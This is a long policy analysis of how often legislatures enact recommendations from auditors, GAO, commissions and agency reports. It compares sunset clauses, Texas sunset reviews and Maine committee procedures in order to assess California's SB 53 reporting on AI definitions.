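One successful recommendation came from a July 2019 State Auditor report on gaps in the oversight of the state's information security. The Department of Technology sets security rules for agencies under the governor's direct authority, but some parts of the state government fall outside that authority. In *Nonreporting Entities' Information Security Compliance* (2023), the Legislative Analyst's Office found 22 of these under one reading of the law.

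Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's AB 2135 required them to adopt federal security standards and to undergo an independent security assessment every two years. The governor approved the bill on September 29, 2022, about three years and two months after the audit. In the opening section of the California Legislature's *AB-2135 Information security* (2022), lawmakers named the 2019 audit and declared their intent to legislate on its recommendations, which makes the link between the audit and the bill unusually clear.

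Even so, AB 2135 made a common practice mandatory. The Legislative Analyst's Office interviewed 17 of the 22 bodies and found that nearly all the bodies outside the department's authority had already undergone a security assessment in the past several years. Most already used the state's policies as the main framework for their security programs. Such a requirement is probably easier to enact than one that would force most of the affected organizations to change.

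It is also not always clear which bodies AB 2135 covers, because state law defines "state agency" in more than one way. Soon after the legislature passed AB 2135, which was based on one report's recommendations, the analysts recommended in another report that the legislature amend the law to identify those bodies.

AB 2135 also created a new reporting duty. By February 1 each year, the bodies it covers must certify to the leaders of both chambers that they comply, and attach a plan for fixing any weaknesses. These certifications are confidential because they could help attackers, so journalists and trade associations can't find problems in them and raise the kind of fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described. The legislature's leaders, or the members and staff they share the documents with, have to notice any problems themselves.

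A later recommendation on the same subject has not succeeded so far. In April 2023 the auditor advised the legislature to require the Department of Technology to plan how it would determine the security status of all the agencies it oversees. The California State Auditor's *Report 2022-114 Recommendation Responses* (2023) recorded "No Action Taken" after 60 days, six months and a year. The same department must write the annual report on the SB 53 definitions.

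A 2024 bill, AB 2777, would have required the department to develop a score for estimating agencies' security, but it died in the Senate. In February 2026, 34 months after the audit, the auditor's page still listed no law that addressed the recommendation. The 2019 recommendations had not become law after 34 months either, so it may be too early to call this recommendation a failure.

### GAO's recommendations to Congress

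Congress appears to act on recommendations much more often than California's legislature, at least according to figures from Congress's own auditor, GAO. GAO calls its recommendations to Congress "matters for congressional consideration." It has made more than 1,150 of them since 2000, and nearly 80% have closed (GAO, 2026). On April 9, 2026, 277 were still open.

GAO closes a matter when Congress has implemented it, but also when changed circumstances have made it irrelevant. For example, a matter about a program could close because the program ended before Congress acted. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share that Congress implemented.

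GAO's *Open Matters for Congressional Consideration* (2023) stated that Congress had "acted on" roughly 80% of matters, and GAO (2024) used the same verb. GAO (2025) changed the wording to "have closed," a weaker claim that seems more accurate.

Nearly 80% also slightly overstates the latest figures. If 277 of about 1,150 matters are open, about 76% have closed. The number of open matters has grown from 218 in June 2023 to 242 in March 2024 and 277 in the latest count. A law passed in 2022 requires GAO to send congressional leaders and the oversight committees a list of open matters every year, much like the list that Howle used to publish in California. The backlog has kept growing, although it might have grown faster without the list.

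Congress fully addressed only 11 matters in the roughly one year between the May 2025 edition and the 2026 one, around 4% of those open, and none closed for becoming irrelevant. At a constant 4% chance of closing each year, 80% of a group of matters would take almost 40 years to close. Congress has closed nearly 80% of all the matters since 2000 in much less time, so it must have closed many of them at a faster rate.

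One likely explanation is that Congress deals with the easy matters early and leaves the hard ones on the list. Only 44% of the open matters are five years old or less. The oldest dates from 2001, when GAO suggested Congress commission an expert panel to study how the government should organize food safety oversight. GAO found no bill in the current or previous Congress that would do this, even though it would require only another study.

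Old recommendations occasionally become law. In January 2008, GAO advised Congress to require the federal government to consider costs more closely when it approves experimental Medicaid programs in the states. In July 2025, more than 17 years later, Congress required the Medicaid agency's chief actuary to certify that such programs will not increase federal spending. The change could save more than $3 billion over ten years.

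As in California, most of the open recommendations have no bill addressing them. GAO identified bills in the current and previous Congresses that would at least partly address 103 of the 277, or 37%.

Since 2015, GAO has excluded its recommendations to Congress from its performance measure for past recommendations, according to a note to its performance results. That measure counts recommendations that agencies implemented, while the 80% figure for Congress counts closed matters. Comparing the two, as CBS did with California's figures, would make Congress's record look better than it is.

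### National security commissions

Research on commissions offers more evidence about why some advice succeeds. Tama's 2011 book *Terrorism and National Security Reform* examines all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Congress or the executive branch set up each of these temporary panels, which included at least one private citizen and could only give advice.

Tama measured commissions' success in two ways, according to reviews of the book by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. The first was whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. The second was the commission's impact on policy, which people familiar with it scored from one to five. These scores ranged from 1.33, for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission, with a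 median of 2.95.

According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, the most successful commissions in Tama's data were those the executive branch created in response to a crisis, which had about half of their recommendations implemented. Commissions not created in response to a crisis generally had about 31% fully adopted. These figures are second-hand, and "implemented" may be a looser standard than "fully adopted," so the real gap could be smaller.

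Recommendations can also be adopted without a new law. In 2005, a commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction proposed 74 reforms, and President Bush told agency heads to report their plans for each one. One proposal was for a national security service within the FBI. Bush overruled the bureau's director, who opposed it, and the FBI had a national security branch within a year. An agency reporting to a legislature has no one like a president who can order others to follow its advice.

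In Tama's statistical tests, commissions tended to have more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch rather than Congress created them, and if they had a relatively narrow task. Tama argues that a crisis makes the status quo unpopular for a short time, and that a commission with a ready proposal can give reformers something to agree on. Congress tends to take longer to set up a commission and appoint its members, so that period may end before the report is ready.

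A report can also go unused until a crisis. In January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that terrorists were likely to attack the United States at home, and few people in Washington paid attention. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman invited the commission's chairs to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A congressional aide interviewed for *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) said that the department would not exist without the commission.

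The aide may be right about the design of the department, but the attacks would very likely have led to a major reorganization anyway. Attribution is especially hard for reports that follow a crisis, because the crisis increases demand for new laws as well as for commissions. Tama tries to address this through case studies and interviews, in which officials often named reforms that they thought would not have happened without a commission.

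The interviews are also open to bias, because many of the 209 people Tama spoke to had served on the commissions or worked for them, and people tend to think well of their own work. Loch Johnson, one of the roundtable's reviewers, questioned rankings that rely on such answers. Johnson also pointed out that some commissions produce quiet administrative changes that a count of adopted proposals would miss.

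Another reviewer, Erik Dahl, thought Tama's standard for success was rather low but reasonable. Tama counts a commission as successful if the government adopts its proposals, even if they later accomplish nothing. Partial adoption can also hide large concessions. Congress created the Director of National Intelligence that the 9/11 Commission had recommended, but removed much of the director's power over budgets and personnel.

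The 9/11 Commission is also an exception to two of Tama's three conditions, since Congress created it and gave it a broad task. Its members issued a unanimous report and then lobbied for it for a long time. With only 51 commissions in the data, the three conditions are best treated as tendencies.

They still point to mixed prospects for California's report on the SB 53 definitions. The report's narrow task and its authorship by an executive agency should help, but it arrives every January whether or not there is a crisis. Tama also argues that commissions get their influence mainly from the panel's independence, stature and bipartisan membership, and less from technical expertise. A technology department can provide expertise but not the joint endorsement of prominent Democrats and Republicans.

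### Comparing the rates

Tama also describes a 1975 study by Thomas Wolanin, who traced the response to 99 commissions and found that the government acted on at least one important recommendation from roughly half of them. This is a much easier standard to meet than the adoption rate for commissions that follow a crisis, although the two figures are similar. If each commission made ten important recommendations, and each recommendation had an independent 7% chance of success, about 52% of commissions would have at least one success, even though 93% of all recommendations would fail.

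The table puts the counts together. It leaves out sunset reviews and law reform commissions, which work under different rules.

| Kind of advice | Sample | What counts as success | Rate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunrise reviews that did not recommend a license | 273 proposed licenses, 15 states, reviews from 1985 to 2017 | No license by 2018 | 69% | The legislature can succeed by doing nothing |
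| State Auditor's recommendations to California's legislature | About 400 over a decade | A new law | About 25% | Recent recommendations have had little time |
| Matters for Congress | More than 1,150 from 2000 to 2026 | Closed for any reason | About 76% | Includes matters that became irrelevant |
| National security commissions created by the executive after a crisis | Some of the 51 that reported from 1981 to 2006 | Adopted by Congress or the executive | About 50% | Second-hand figure; the crisis itself creates demand for reform |
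| National security commissions without a crisis | Others of the 51 | Fully adopted by Congress or the executive | About 31% | Second-hand figure |
| Wolanin's commissions | 99 commissions | Action on at least one important recommendation | About 50% | One success is enough |

The threefold difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of how much more responsive Congress is to its auditor than California's legislature is. GAO's figure covers 26 years and includes matters that no longer apply, while CBS looked at a decade of recommendations and counted only those that led to a new law. Congress may still be more responsive, but a fair comparison would follow recommendations of the same age and count only those enacted.

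Whether a recommendation counts as enacted can depend on the time limit. AB 2135 passed 38 months after the audit, so it would count as a failure under Tama's two-year limit but a success in the CBS count, which has no fixed limit for each recommendation. The 2025 Medicaid law would count as a failure under any limit shorter than 17 years. A longer limit includes more slow successes like these, but it also includes more laws that probably had causes other than the reports.

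The enactment rate also depends on how difficult the recommendations are to enact. An auditor could raise it by recommending only small changes that legislators already support, or laws that codify existing practice. One of GAO's open recommendations to Congress would have Medicare pay the same amount for an office visit wherever it takes place, which could save almost $157 billion over ten years. Any hospitals or clinics that now receive the higher payments have a reason to object. Dropping the proposal could raise GAO's enactment rate, but it would make GAO's advice to Congress worse.

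Auditors and commissions also have advantages that an agency writing a routine mandated report usually lacks. Legislators often choose the subjects of audits themselves, and auditors are independent of the agencies they examine. A commission can have famous members who give interviews and lobby for its proposals. When an agency reports on its own work, legislators may suspect it of seeking more money or power.

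An agency has one advantage over an auditor, because a governor is less likely to veto a change that the governor's own department recommended, and the department is unlikely to lobby against it. This could matter, since agency resistance and vetoes stopped some of the California audit bills. It doesn't help with the larger group of recommendations that never made it into a bill.

The California auditor's rate of one in four is probably the best starting point for the SB 53 report, because it comes from the same legislature and counts only new laws. It is well above the rate implied by the first section's invented probabilities, under which only 6% of reports led to a law even after someone with influence had read them. The rate for recommendations in routine agency reports is probably lower than one in four, since legislators usually start out paying less attention to those reports, and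 trusting them less, than audits they requested. A modest update to a definition might have a better than average chance of being enacted, especially if the governor supports it and no developer objects.

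## Whether deadlines and expiry dates make legislatures act

Most of the recommendations that failed in California and in Congress were never put into a bill, and legislators lost nothing by not acting on them. A date written into the statute might change that, depending on the kind of date. A deadline sets when an agency must send its report. A sunset clause on a report ends the agency's duty to report, but the law the report covers continues. A sunset clause on a law ends the law unless the legislature renews it.

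| Date in the statute | What happens if the legislature does nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Deadline for the agency's report | The law stays the same, whether or not the report arrives |
| Sunset clause on the report | The agency stops reporting and the law stays the same |
| Sunset clause on the law | The law ends |

Only a sunset clause on the law itself gives legislators a reason to act, because the law expires if they do nothing, and that reason applies only to those who want to keep it. A report deadline puts pressure on the agency, but often not much. Half of the federal reports that GAO checked for 1979 were more than 180 days late, and California agencies filed about 8% of the reports due in 2024 on time.

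Legislatures sometimes combine a report deadline with an expiry date. California ordered an evaluation of its Consumer Power and Conservation Financing Authority, due on January 1, 2005, that would include advice on whether the state would still need the authority after January 1, 2007. This left two years to pass a bill. The California Legislature's *AB 1585* (2010) includes the order in a list of old report mandates.

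### Expiry dates on reports

AB 1585 also added section 10231.5 to California's Government Code. Under that section, any bill that would make a state agency report to the legislature must include a clause ending that duty within four years of the bill taking effect. If the report is due every four years or less often, the limit is four years after the due date.

The Legislative Counsel, whose office drafts bills for members, must include the clause unless the person who asked for the bill says otherwise. The section sets no penalty for a bill without the clause, and a later statute normally overrides an earlier one. In practice, then, any member can have the four-year limit left out of a bill.

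Despite its limit on reporting mandates, California now has more than five times as many as in 2000. The number might have grown faster without the limit. Some of these mandates may no longer be in force, because the law lets a bill make a reporting duty inoperative without deleting it from the code.

A four-year limit is also short compared with the time recommendations take to become law. California's information security bill, AB 2135, passed 38 months after the audit behind it, and legislatures that overruled a sunrise review took eight years on average. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires its first report on definitions a year later. On a similar schedule, a four-year limit would allow only three or four reports.

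AB 1585 dealt with the backlog by removing many old entries from the official list of reports. One was a 2001 order for the Attorney General to recommend how people barred from having guns could legally dispose of them, including the exact changes needed in the firearms statutes. The recommendation had been due in June 2002. Deleting the entry made the list easier to use, but it also made legislators less likely to ask what had happened to the recommendation.

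Congress instead used the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 to end a large group of annual and other regular reports at once, on May 15, 2000, except for any it exempted. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Congressional information* section list at least six laws from December 2000 to March 2004 that exempted specific reports.

One of the first exemptions covered the President's budget and anything else required by a law on the federal budget, which suggests the original list was indiscriminate. Another law that month protected 37 more provisions, many about housing and banking. In November 2002, two and a half years after the cutoff, Congress exempted ten reports on water pollution, including one on the condition of the nation's lakes.

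These exemptions are some of the best evidence of which reports members of Congress valued, because someone had to put each one into a bill. A missing exemption is harder to interpret, because Congress may not have wanted the report, or nobody may have noticed in time that it was ending. The list of reports due to end included parts of GAO's annual report on what information Congress needed from agencies, although the exemption for budget laws may have saved them.

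The act applied only to reports on an existing list, so it did not affect later mandates. About 25 years after it eliminated reports on that list, Ho and colleagues found 4,638 recurring reports in federal law.

### Reviewing old mandates

Maryland's *Duty to review reporting requirements for agencies* requires the legislature's staff, the Department of Legislative Services, to review reporting mandates before each new term of the General Assembly. The department consults the agencies, makes recommendations to a committee of legislators and drafts a bill to repeal or change mandates that have become obsolete or duplicative.

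A mandate continues after this review unless the legislature passes the bill, whereas a mandate with a sunset clause ends unless the legislature renews it. The review is less likely to end a useful report by accident, but it also leaves more useless ones in place. Staff at four Maryland agencies still thought the state should eliminate or merge nearly 20% of their reports.

The federal government has had a similar process since 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024). Each year, agencies identify reports they consider outdated or duplicative and consult the congressional committees. The President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the proposals, and the President may then send them to Congress. The process doesn't cover reports that the President writes.

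Both chambers have passed identical provisions to change this process. One would make agencies include their proposals in their annual budget requests, where the relevant committees might be more likely to notice them. But each chamber passed the provisions in a different package, and neither package had become law by December 2024.

### Why old mandates survive

Dionne (2016) argues in *Report Stalemate* that reporting mandates last so long because ending one takes a new law. Congress loses interest in a report over time, but it has little reason to repeal the mandate because the executive branch does the work. The President therefore has to persuade Congress to act. A Congress controlled by the other party will want something in return, and no President will give up much to get rid of a minor report.

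One of Dionne's examples is a 1978 law that requires the Secretary of State to report on Cyprus every two months. The law was still in force in 2016, although OMB said the reports had contained nothing new for many years.

Dionne tested the argument on OMB's first list of unwanted reports, tracing 319 of them through the federal code. Repeal was 92% less likely when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency than under unified government, and 95% less likely after adjusting for the size of the majority and the length of the legislation. Divided government also made Congress less likely to expand a mandate, which Dionne attributes to the President's veto.

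The direction of the effect is plausible, but the 95% figure is probably too precise. Congress repealed only about 70 of the mandates, and the results on changes to mandates are based on 21 reductions and 23 expansions. The analysis also treats each mandate as a separate case, so a few laws that each repealed many mandates could account for much of the difference.

A bigger problem is that the sample comes from a list of mandates still in force when agencies compiled it, so it misses nearly all of those that earlier Congresses had ended. A Republican Congress passed the 1995 act and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed it, so a divided government carried out one of the largest purges of reports on record. The mandates that the act ended for good aren't in Dionne's data.

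Democrats have held California's governorship and both legislative chambers since 2011, so party conflict can't explain the buildup of mandates there either. Unified government should have made mandates easier to add and to repeal, yet California has mostly added them. This fits the first part of Dionne's argument better than the part about parties, because legislators who bear none of the cost have little reason to repeal old mandates. A sunset clause solves that problem by ending the mandate unless the legislature renews it.

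### How the Texas sunset process works

A sunset clause on a report can reduce paperwork, but it can't make a legislature act on the report's contents. Texas instead puts expiry dates on agencies, through a process it created in 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that most agencies cease to exist on a date set in state law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. The commission has 134 agencies and other bodies on its calendar.

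The review begins well over a year before the expiry date. The agency submits a self-evaluation, and the commission's staff then do their own research and take confidential comments from the public. They ask whether Texas still needs the agency, how well it works and whether another agency duplicates its work. They also ask whether the agency's required reports are useful. They then publish a report with recommendations.

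The recommendations then go to the commission itself, which has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. It holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify. At a second meeting, the members vote on what to recommend. They can order an agency to change its management without a new law, but changes to statutes have to go to the legislature.

Each agency under review normally gets a sunset bill, and the first version contains the commission's recommendations for new law. The bill then goes through the same committees and votes as any other, and legislators can remove recommendations or add their own. If the bill fails and the agency is subject to abolition, it has up to a year to close down, unless the legislature moves its work elsewhere.

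The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports that the legislature has passed 80% of its statutory recommendations since 2001. That is more than three times the rate for the California State Auditor's recommendations to lawmakers. In 2025, the Texas legislature adopted 78% of the commission's statutory recommendations and 57% of its funding recommendations, or 76% of the two combined, according to the commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

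The commission counts the recommendations its members voted for, which may differ from those its staff proposed. Ten of the 12 members are legislators, and they can drop ideas their colleagues would reject. An auditor's recommendations don't go through such a filter, so part of the gap between Texas and California comes from what each state counts.

Agencies rarely disappear after a sunset review. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, after which Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54 (about 9%). In most cases, the expiry date gives legislators an occasion to change an agency they intend to keep.

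### How much the expiry date contributes

The 2025 results allow a small test of whether the threat of abolition makes legislatures act, because nine of the 12 agencies under review would have continued even if the legislature had done nothing.

Of the eight sunset bills, three concerned agencies that could expire, and two of these passed. The other five concerned bodies that could not expire, and four of those passed. If expiry dates were the main reason Texas adopts so many recommendations, the second group of bills should have passed less often than the first.

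Eight bills are too few to settle the question, and the comparison is not entirely fair. The four that passed without the threat of abolition concerned river authorities and had no effect on the state budget, so they were probably easier to pass. But the results suggest that other parts of the process matter too, such as having legislators on the commission and a bill ready to introduce.

The sunset commission had found that the Texas Lottery Commission was passive in important parts of its work. After further missteps by the agency, the legislature refused to pass the sunset bill that would have continued it, and the agency ceased to exist on September 1, 2025.

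Texas legislators still wanted a lottery, so they passed a different bill, SB 3070, which moved the games to the state's licensing department. The bill included many of the Sunset Advisory Commission's recommendations. It also banned courier services that deliver lottery tickets and gave the lottery program a new expiry date in 2029.

The sunset bill for the Texas Ethics Commission failed in the same session. Legislators had no comparable reason to try again, because that agency was not subject to abolition and continued under the existing law. Its next review is 12 years away.

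The expiry date probably explains some of the difference, since the lottery would have had no agency to run it without a new law. But the lottery was also the subject of a public controversy, which might have led to a new law even without an expiry date.

Texas agencies appear to carry out many of the management changes that need no legislation. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *A Report on the Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (2024) checked 37 changes that agencies had reported as complete and confirmed 33 (89%). That figure measures the accuracy of the agencies' claims, so it can't be compared with the legislature's 80% adoption rate.

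### What happened to occupational licenses

Licensing is a hard test for expiry dates because license holders have a strong reason to defend their licenses. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the Texas process eliminated 68 types of license, registration and permit, which more than 100,000 businesses and people held.

The Sunset Advisory Commission describes these fields as low-risk and gives cemetery brokers, real estate instructors and guard dog trainers as examples. The boards that license accountants, dentists, nurses and pharmacists had reviews in 2017 or 2019, and all remain on the calendar for 2033.

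That may be the right outcome, since few people would want unlicensed dentists. It may also be that large professions can organize to save their licenses, while small groups such as guard dog trainers can't. Either way, the expiry dates gave Texas a regular opportunity to remove minor licenses, and Texas kept the major ones.

### Expired authorizations in Congress

Congress also puts expiry dates on many programs, with much weaker results. The law that creates a federal program often has no end date. A separate provision, called an authorization of appropriations, may state how much money Congress expects to provide and for how long. When this provision expires, the program still exists and Congress can still fund it.

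Congress often keeps funding activities after their authorizations expire. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026. The office could link 512 of them to money that Congress provided for that year, a total of $494 billion. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire before the end of that year.

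According to the Congressional Budget Office, Congress provided $516 billion under expired authorizations in fiscal year 2024, and nearly two thirds of it went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than a decade earlier.

House and Senate rules can block spending that has no current authorization, but both chambers have often waived them, so programs are seldom at risk when committees fail to renew them. *Zombie Programs and a 500 Billion Oversight Failure*, by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, treats this as a breakdown of oversight. That slightly overstates the problem, because Congress still votes on the money every year. But Congress often skips the broader review of whether the program's law needs changing, which is when an agency's recommendations would be most useful.

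The contrast with the Texas lottery suggests that an expiry date makes legislators act only if something they value will stop on that date. Adding more expiry dates to federal law would achieve little as long as Congress could keep funding programs after their dates had passed.

### The costs of expiry dates

Even a real expiry date may lead legislators to vote without much thought. California legislators acted because the state's inspection exemption for agricultural vehicles needed renewal, but they voted a day before the Highway Patrol released its report.

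Legislatures can also postpone expiry dates. In 2025 the Texas Legislature moved the expiry of the state's Juvenile Justice Department from 2027 to 2031 and ordered only a limited review in the meantime. This was a mild case, because the department had gone through a review in 2023. But if a legislature often granted such extensions, agencies would have little reason to take the dates seriously.

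Thorough reviews also cost money. The Texas commission estimates that it has produced $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received, which implies a budget of about $65 million over 40 years. Most of the gain it expects from the 2025 session depends on the prison system placing inmates in rehabilitation programs more quickly. Still, $65 million is modest for a state as large as Texas, and a smaller state could review fewer agencies.

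Another danger is that a law will lapse by accident. The 1995 act would have ended the legal duty to submit the President's budget if Congress had not added an exemption. Losing a report usually does little harm, and Congress can revive it later. But if a law that protects the public lapses, people may be hurt while it is out of force.

The most serious drawback of an expiry date is the leverage it gives a law's opponents. Repealing a permanent law normally requires both chambers and the governor, but any one of the three can block a renewal.

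Suppose, for illustration, that each chamber and the governor has a 90% chance of supporting a law whenever it comes up, independently of the others. All three will support renewal 73% of the time, so the law has only a 39% chance of surviving three renewals. If the law were permanent, repeal would require all three to oppose it at once, which would happen about one time in a thousand.

Real decisions aren't independent of one another, and supporters can usually offer a compromise before a law expires, though the compromise may weaken the law. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed that one official can block AI legislation in California. If SB 53 had to be renewed every few years, each renewal would let its supporters update the definitions but would also give the business groups that opposed it a chance to end it.

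### Choosing what happens by default

Opponents gain this leverage because the default outcome is no law. Legislators can choose a different default through an action-forcing provision, which makes something happen automatically if the legislature or an agency does not act by a set date. The automatic result can be the expiry of a law, as with a sunset clause, or a new requirement.

*Statutory Hammers* (Lipton 2026) describes how Congress used such a provision for mortgages in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act set strict lending standards, including a duty to check whether borrowers could afford to repay, and let the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adjust those standards by regulation. If the bureau had not issued its rules within 18 months of opening, many of the strict standards would have taken effect automatically.

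Congress also required any rules that departed from the statutory standards to take effect within a year of the bureau issuing them, so lenders couldn't lobby for one extension after another.

Lenders therefore had a reason to help write workable rules. They supplied extensive data and warned that the proposed treatment of fees would make small loans more expensive or harder to get. The bureau refused to exempt small loans completely but changed the limits on their fees. No lawsuits followed, and more than a decade later mortgage industry groups asked the Supreme Court to protect the rules.

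Other parts of the same act set deadlines with no automatic consequence for missing them. For example, Congress gave regulators nine months from July 2010 to write rules on pay at financial firms, and the regulators have never finished them.

Lipton, of the Roosevelt Institute, also contrasts the mortgage rules with Dodd-Frank's limit on the fees merchants pay when customers use debit cards. Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep these fees "reasonable and proportional" to costs but set no cap that would apply by default. Litigation over the Federal Reserve's rule was still going on in 2026. Lipton argues that banks had nothing to lose by suing, because striking down the rule would leave their fees unregulated.

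This comparison has two weaknesses. Merchants brought the lawsuits that Lipton describes because they thought the Federal Reserve had set the cap too high, and they could have lost a great deal if a court had struck down the rule and left nothing in its place. The mortgage rules also followed a crisis that mortgage lending had helped to cause, when lenders may have been unusually willing to accept regulation. The case for automatic defaults is plausible, but one success is not enough to support it.

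Dodd-Frank's provision also pressured an agency and an industry, whereas a report mandate must get the legislature to respond. A comparable rule for SB 53 might let the Department of Technology's recommended definitions take effect on a set date unless the legislature voted to change or reject them. Legislators would then have a strong reason to read the report, and the rest of the law would stay in force whatever they decided. But this would give an executive agency much of the power that the bill's sponsors took from the Attorney General to satisfy opponents, so it might have been just as hard to pass.

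## Whether committees, hearings and draft bills make a difference

Few legislatures would agree to let an agency's recommendations become law unless they objected. A milder option is to make someone in the legislature responsible for the report. A statute can name a committee to receive it, authorize that committee to introduce a bill, or require the agency to attach a draft bill. It can also create a duty to respond, a legal obligation to answer the recommendations publicly by a deadline.

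### Naming a recipient

No one in particular is responsible for a report addressed to "the Legislature," whereas a committee has staff who know the subject and a chair who can schedule a hearing. An agency also needs the committee's goodwill for its own bills, so it has some reason to send the report on time.

In Oklahoma, 35 of the 453 active mandates name only "the Legislature" as the recipient, according to the Legislative Office of Fiscal Transparency. Another 101 name a particular committee, leader or member of staff. Most require the report to go to the presiding officers, who are responsible for a whole chamber and may have no special interest in the subject.

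The evaluators advised the legislature to name specific office holders instead of "the Legislature". They also recommended that whoever tracks the reports tell committee chairs which agencies under their oversight are complying. The second proposal looks more useful, because chairs can't ask about a missing report they have never heard of.

Both proposals are the evaluators' judgment. They did not compare what happened to reports with different recipients, and one of their findings suggests that naming a recipient in the statute is not enough. Most of the regular reports that agencies had to send by law to two particular legislative offices did not arrive in 2024.

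### What California's SB 259 changed

California has made the committee named in a statute matter less, apparently by accident. The older version of the California Legislature's *CA Gov't Code Section 9795* required agencies to send reports meant for members generally to three central offices, including the Legislative Counsel's. It did not mention reports that a statute addressed to a committee.

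SB 259, a 2023 bill by Senator Kelly Seyarto, extended the rule to reports that agencies must send to committees, starting January 1, 2024. The amended text, in the California Legislature's *CA Govt Code § 9795* (2024), requires agencies to send these reports to the same three offices instead of to the committees. Every member of the relevant house gets a summary of at most one page. Members who want the full report have to ask for it.

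Under a literal reading, naming a committee in a California statute no longer determines where the report goes. Committees probably still get many reports directly, since some lawmakers told CalMatters they got them that way. But a committee that doesn't receive a report no longer has a clear basis in the statute for complaining.

According to the Assembly Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review's *SB 259* (2023), Seyarto instead wanted constituents to see the information their representatives used. The original bill would only have required agencies to post their committee reports online. The committee's staff suggested amending the existing section rather than adding a new one, and the final bill also applied that section's delivery rule to committee reports. The staff analysis covers public access and website links but not what the change would mean for committees.

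California's SB 259 made reports easier for the public to find, which could help outside groups draw attention to problems. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill in the floor votes listed in CalMatters' *SB 259* (2023). The current text, in the California Legislature's *Government Code section 9795*, also replaces the Senate's printed copy with an electronic one. A summary sent to 120 legislators may reach one who cares about the subject, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for acting on it.

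### Letting the committee introduce a bill

Maine goes further and authorizes the committee that receives a report to write a bill in response. Its joint standing committees include members of both chambers. Under Rule 353 of the Maine Legislature's *Joint Rules*, a study group can include proposed legislation in its report but can't introduce it. The committee that receives the report may introduce a bill on the subject during the same session. If the report is addressed to the legislature as a whole, the committee responsible for the subject may introduce the bill, so failing to name a committee does less harm than it would in Oklahoma.

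In *Orientation Materials*, a memo to Maine's insurance committee, McCarthy Reid (2023) explains that the rule also covers other studies required by law, including those by agencies. A committee can get the same authority from a particular statute or from an order that both chambers pass. In each case, the committee needs a majority vote to send out a bill.

The vote usually commits members only to having the bill printed and sent back to them for a public hearing, and they can attach a statement that they take no position on its contents. This makes it easier to get past the step where most recommendations in California and Congress failed, because no individual legislator has to sponsor the bill and members don't have to agree with a proposal to give it a hearing.

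Many Maine statutes repeat, for a specific report, the committees' authority to report out legislation. *Me. Stat. tit. 22 § 3923* requires a department to send certain annual reports to the committees on health and education by December 15. It also authorizes the committees "to report out legislation in any legislative session." The general rule covers only the session to which a report is submitted, so this provision gives the committees more time.

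The Maine Legislature's *Me. Stat. tit. 1 § 2703* goes further by requiring each committee that gets a report under that law to review it and send recommendations to the judiciary committee. The judiciary committee must also review the report and may then introduce a bill, but it doesn't have to.

Counting the bills that result is difficult. The Maine Legislature's *Summary of Committee Actions* for 2025 lists one bill, out of 1,988, that a committee wrote under a law or joint order and sent straight to the floor. The 2026 summary lists three such bills. The 129th Legislature's summary lists eight in its first regular session, and the 128th Legislature's lists three.

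These 15 bills are a minimum, because the summaries count such bills separately only if they did not go back to the committee. Bills usually do go back, and those are counted among the ordinary bills that committees considered. Even a full count would not give an enactment rate for reports, because it would mix bills that followed reports with bills that followed joint orders.

A committee's authority to respond to a report with a bill also doesn't ensure that the report arrives on time. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Rules of Procedure* includes a list of reports for the State and Local Government Committee, four of which were overdue in 2023. The committee had authority to respond to three of them with a bill.

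One of the three was a University of Maine study of whether the state should move permanently to Atlantic Standard Time. It was due in February 2022, and the committee's authority to propose a bill on it covered only that year's session. In 2023 Senator Richard Bennett requested a bill to adopt Atlantic time and, separately, a resolve directing the university to study its effects. A second overdue report concerned a monument to victims of the COVID-19 pandemic, and another senator requested a bill on a COVID-19 memorial. Evidently, members who cared about these subjects could propose a law without a report or a committee's authority.

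The Levin Center (2021), which studies legislative oversight, thought Maine's joint committees used scarce staff efficiently and found examples of vigorous oversight. It based this assessment on how the committees work and did not measure how many reports led to laws.

### A stronger version for agency rules

Maine uses a more forceful procedure for important agency regulations, which it calls major substantive rules. At first, an agency can adopt such a rule only provisionally. If the agency submits the rule between July 1 and the second Friday in January, staff automatically prepare a resolve, a form of legislation, to authorize it. The committee responsible for the subject then usually holds a public hearing.

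According to McCarthy Reid's memo, if the legislature fails to act, a rule can still take effect, but only if the agency submitted it on time. The agency therefore has a reason to meet the deadline, and legislators who dislike a rule have a reason to read it before the session ends.

In the 2025 and 2026 sessions, the legislature reviewed 21 of these rules. It authorized 11 as written and eight with changes, and declined to authorize the other two. The eight changes suggest that the committees did not approve rules automatically.

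This is some of the best evidence that an automatic bill with a meaningful default gets attention, but it doesn't apply directly to ordinary recommendations. The legislature had already made the hardest political decision when it gave these agencies the power to make rules on the subject. SB 53 gives no agency that power over its definitions.

### Requiring a draft bill

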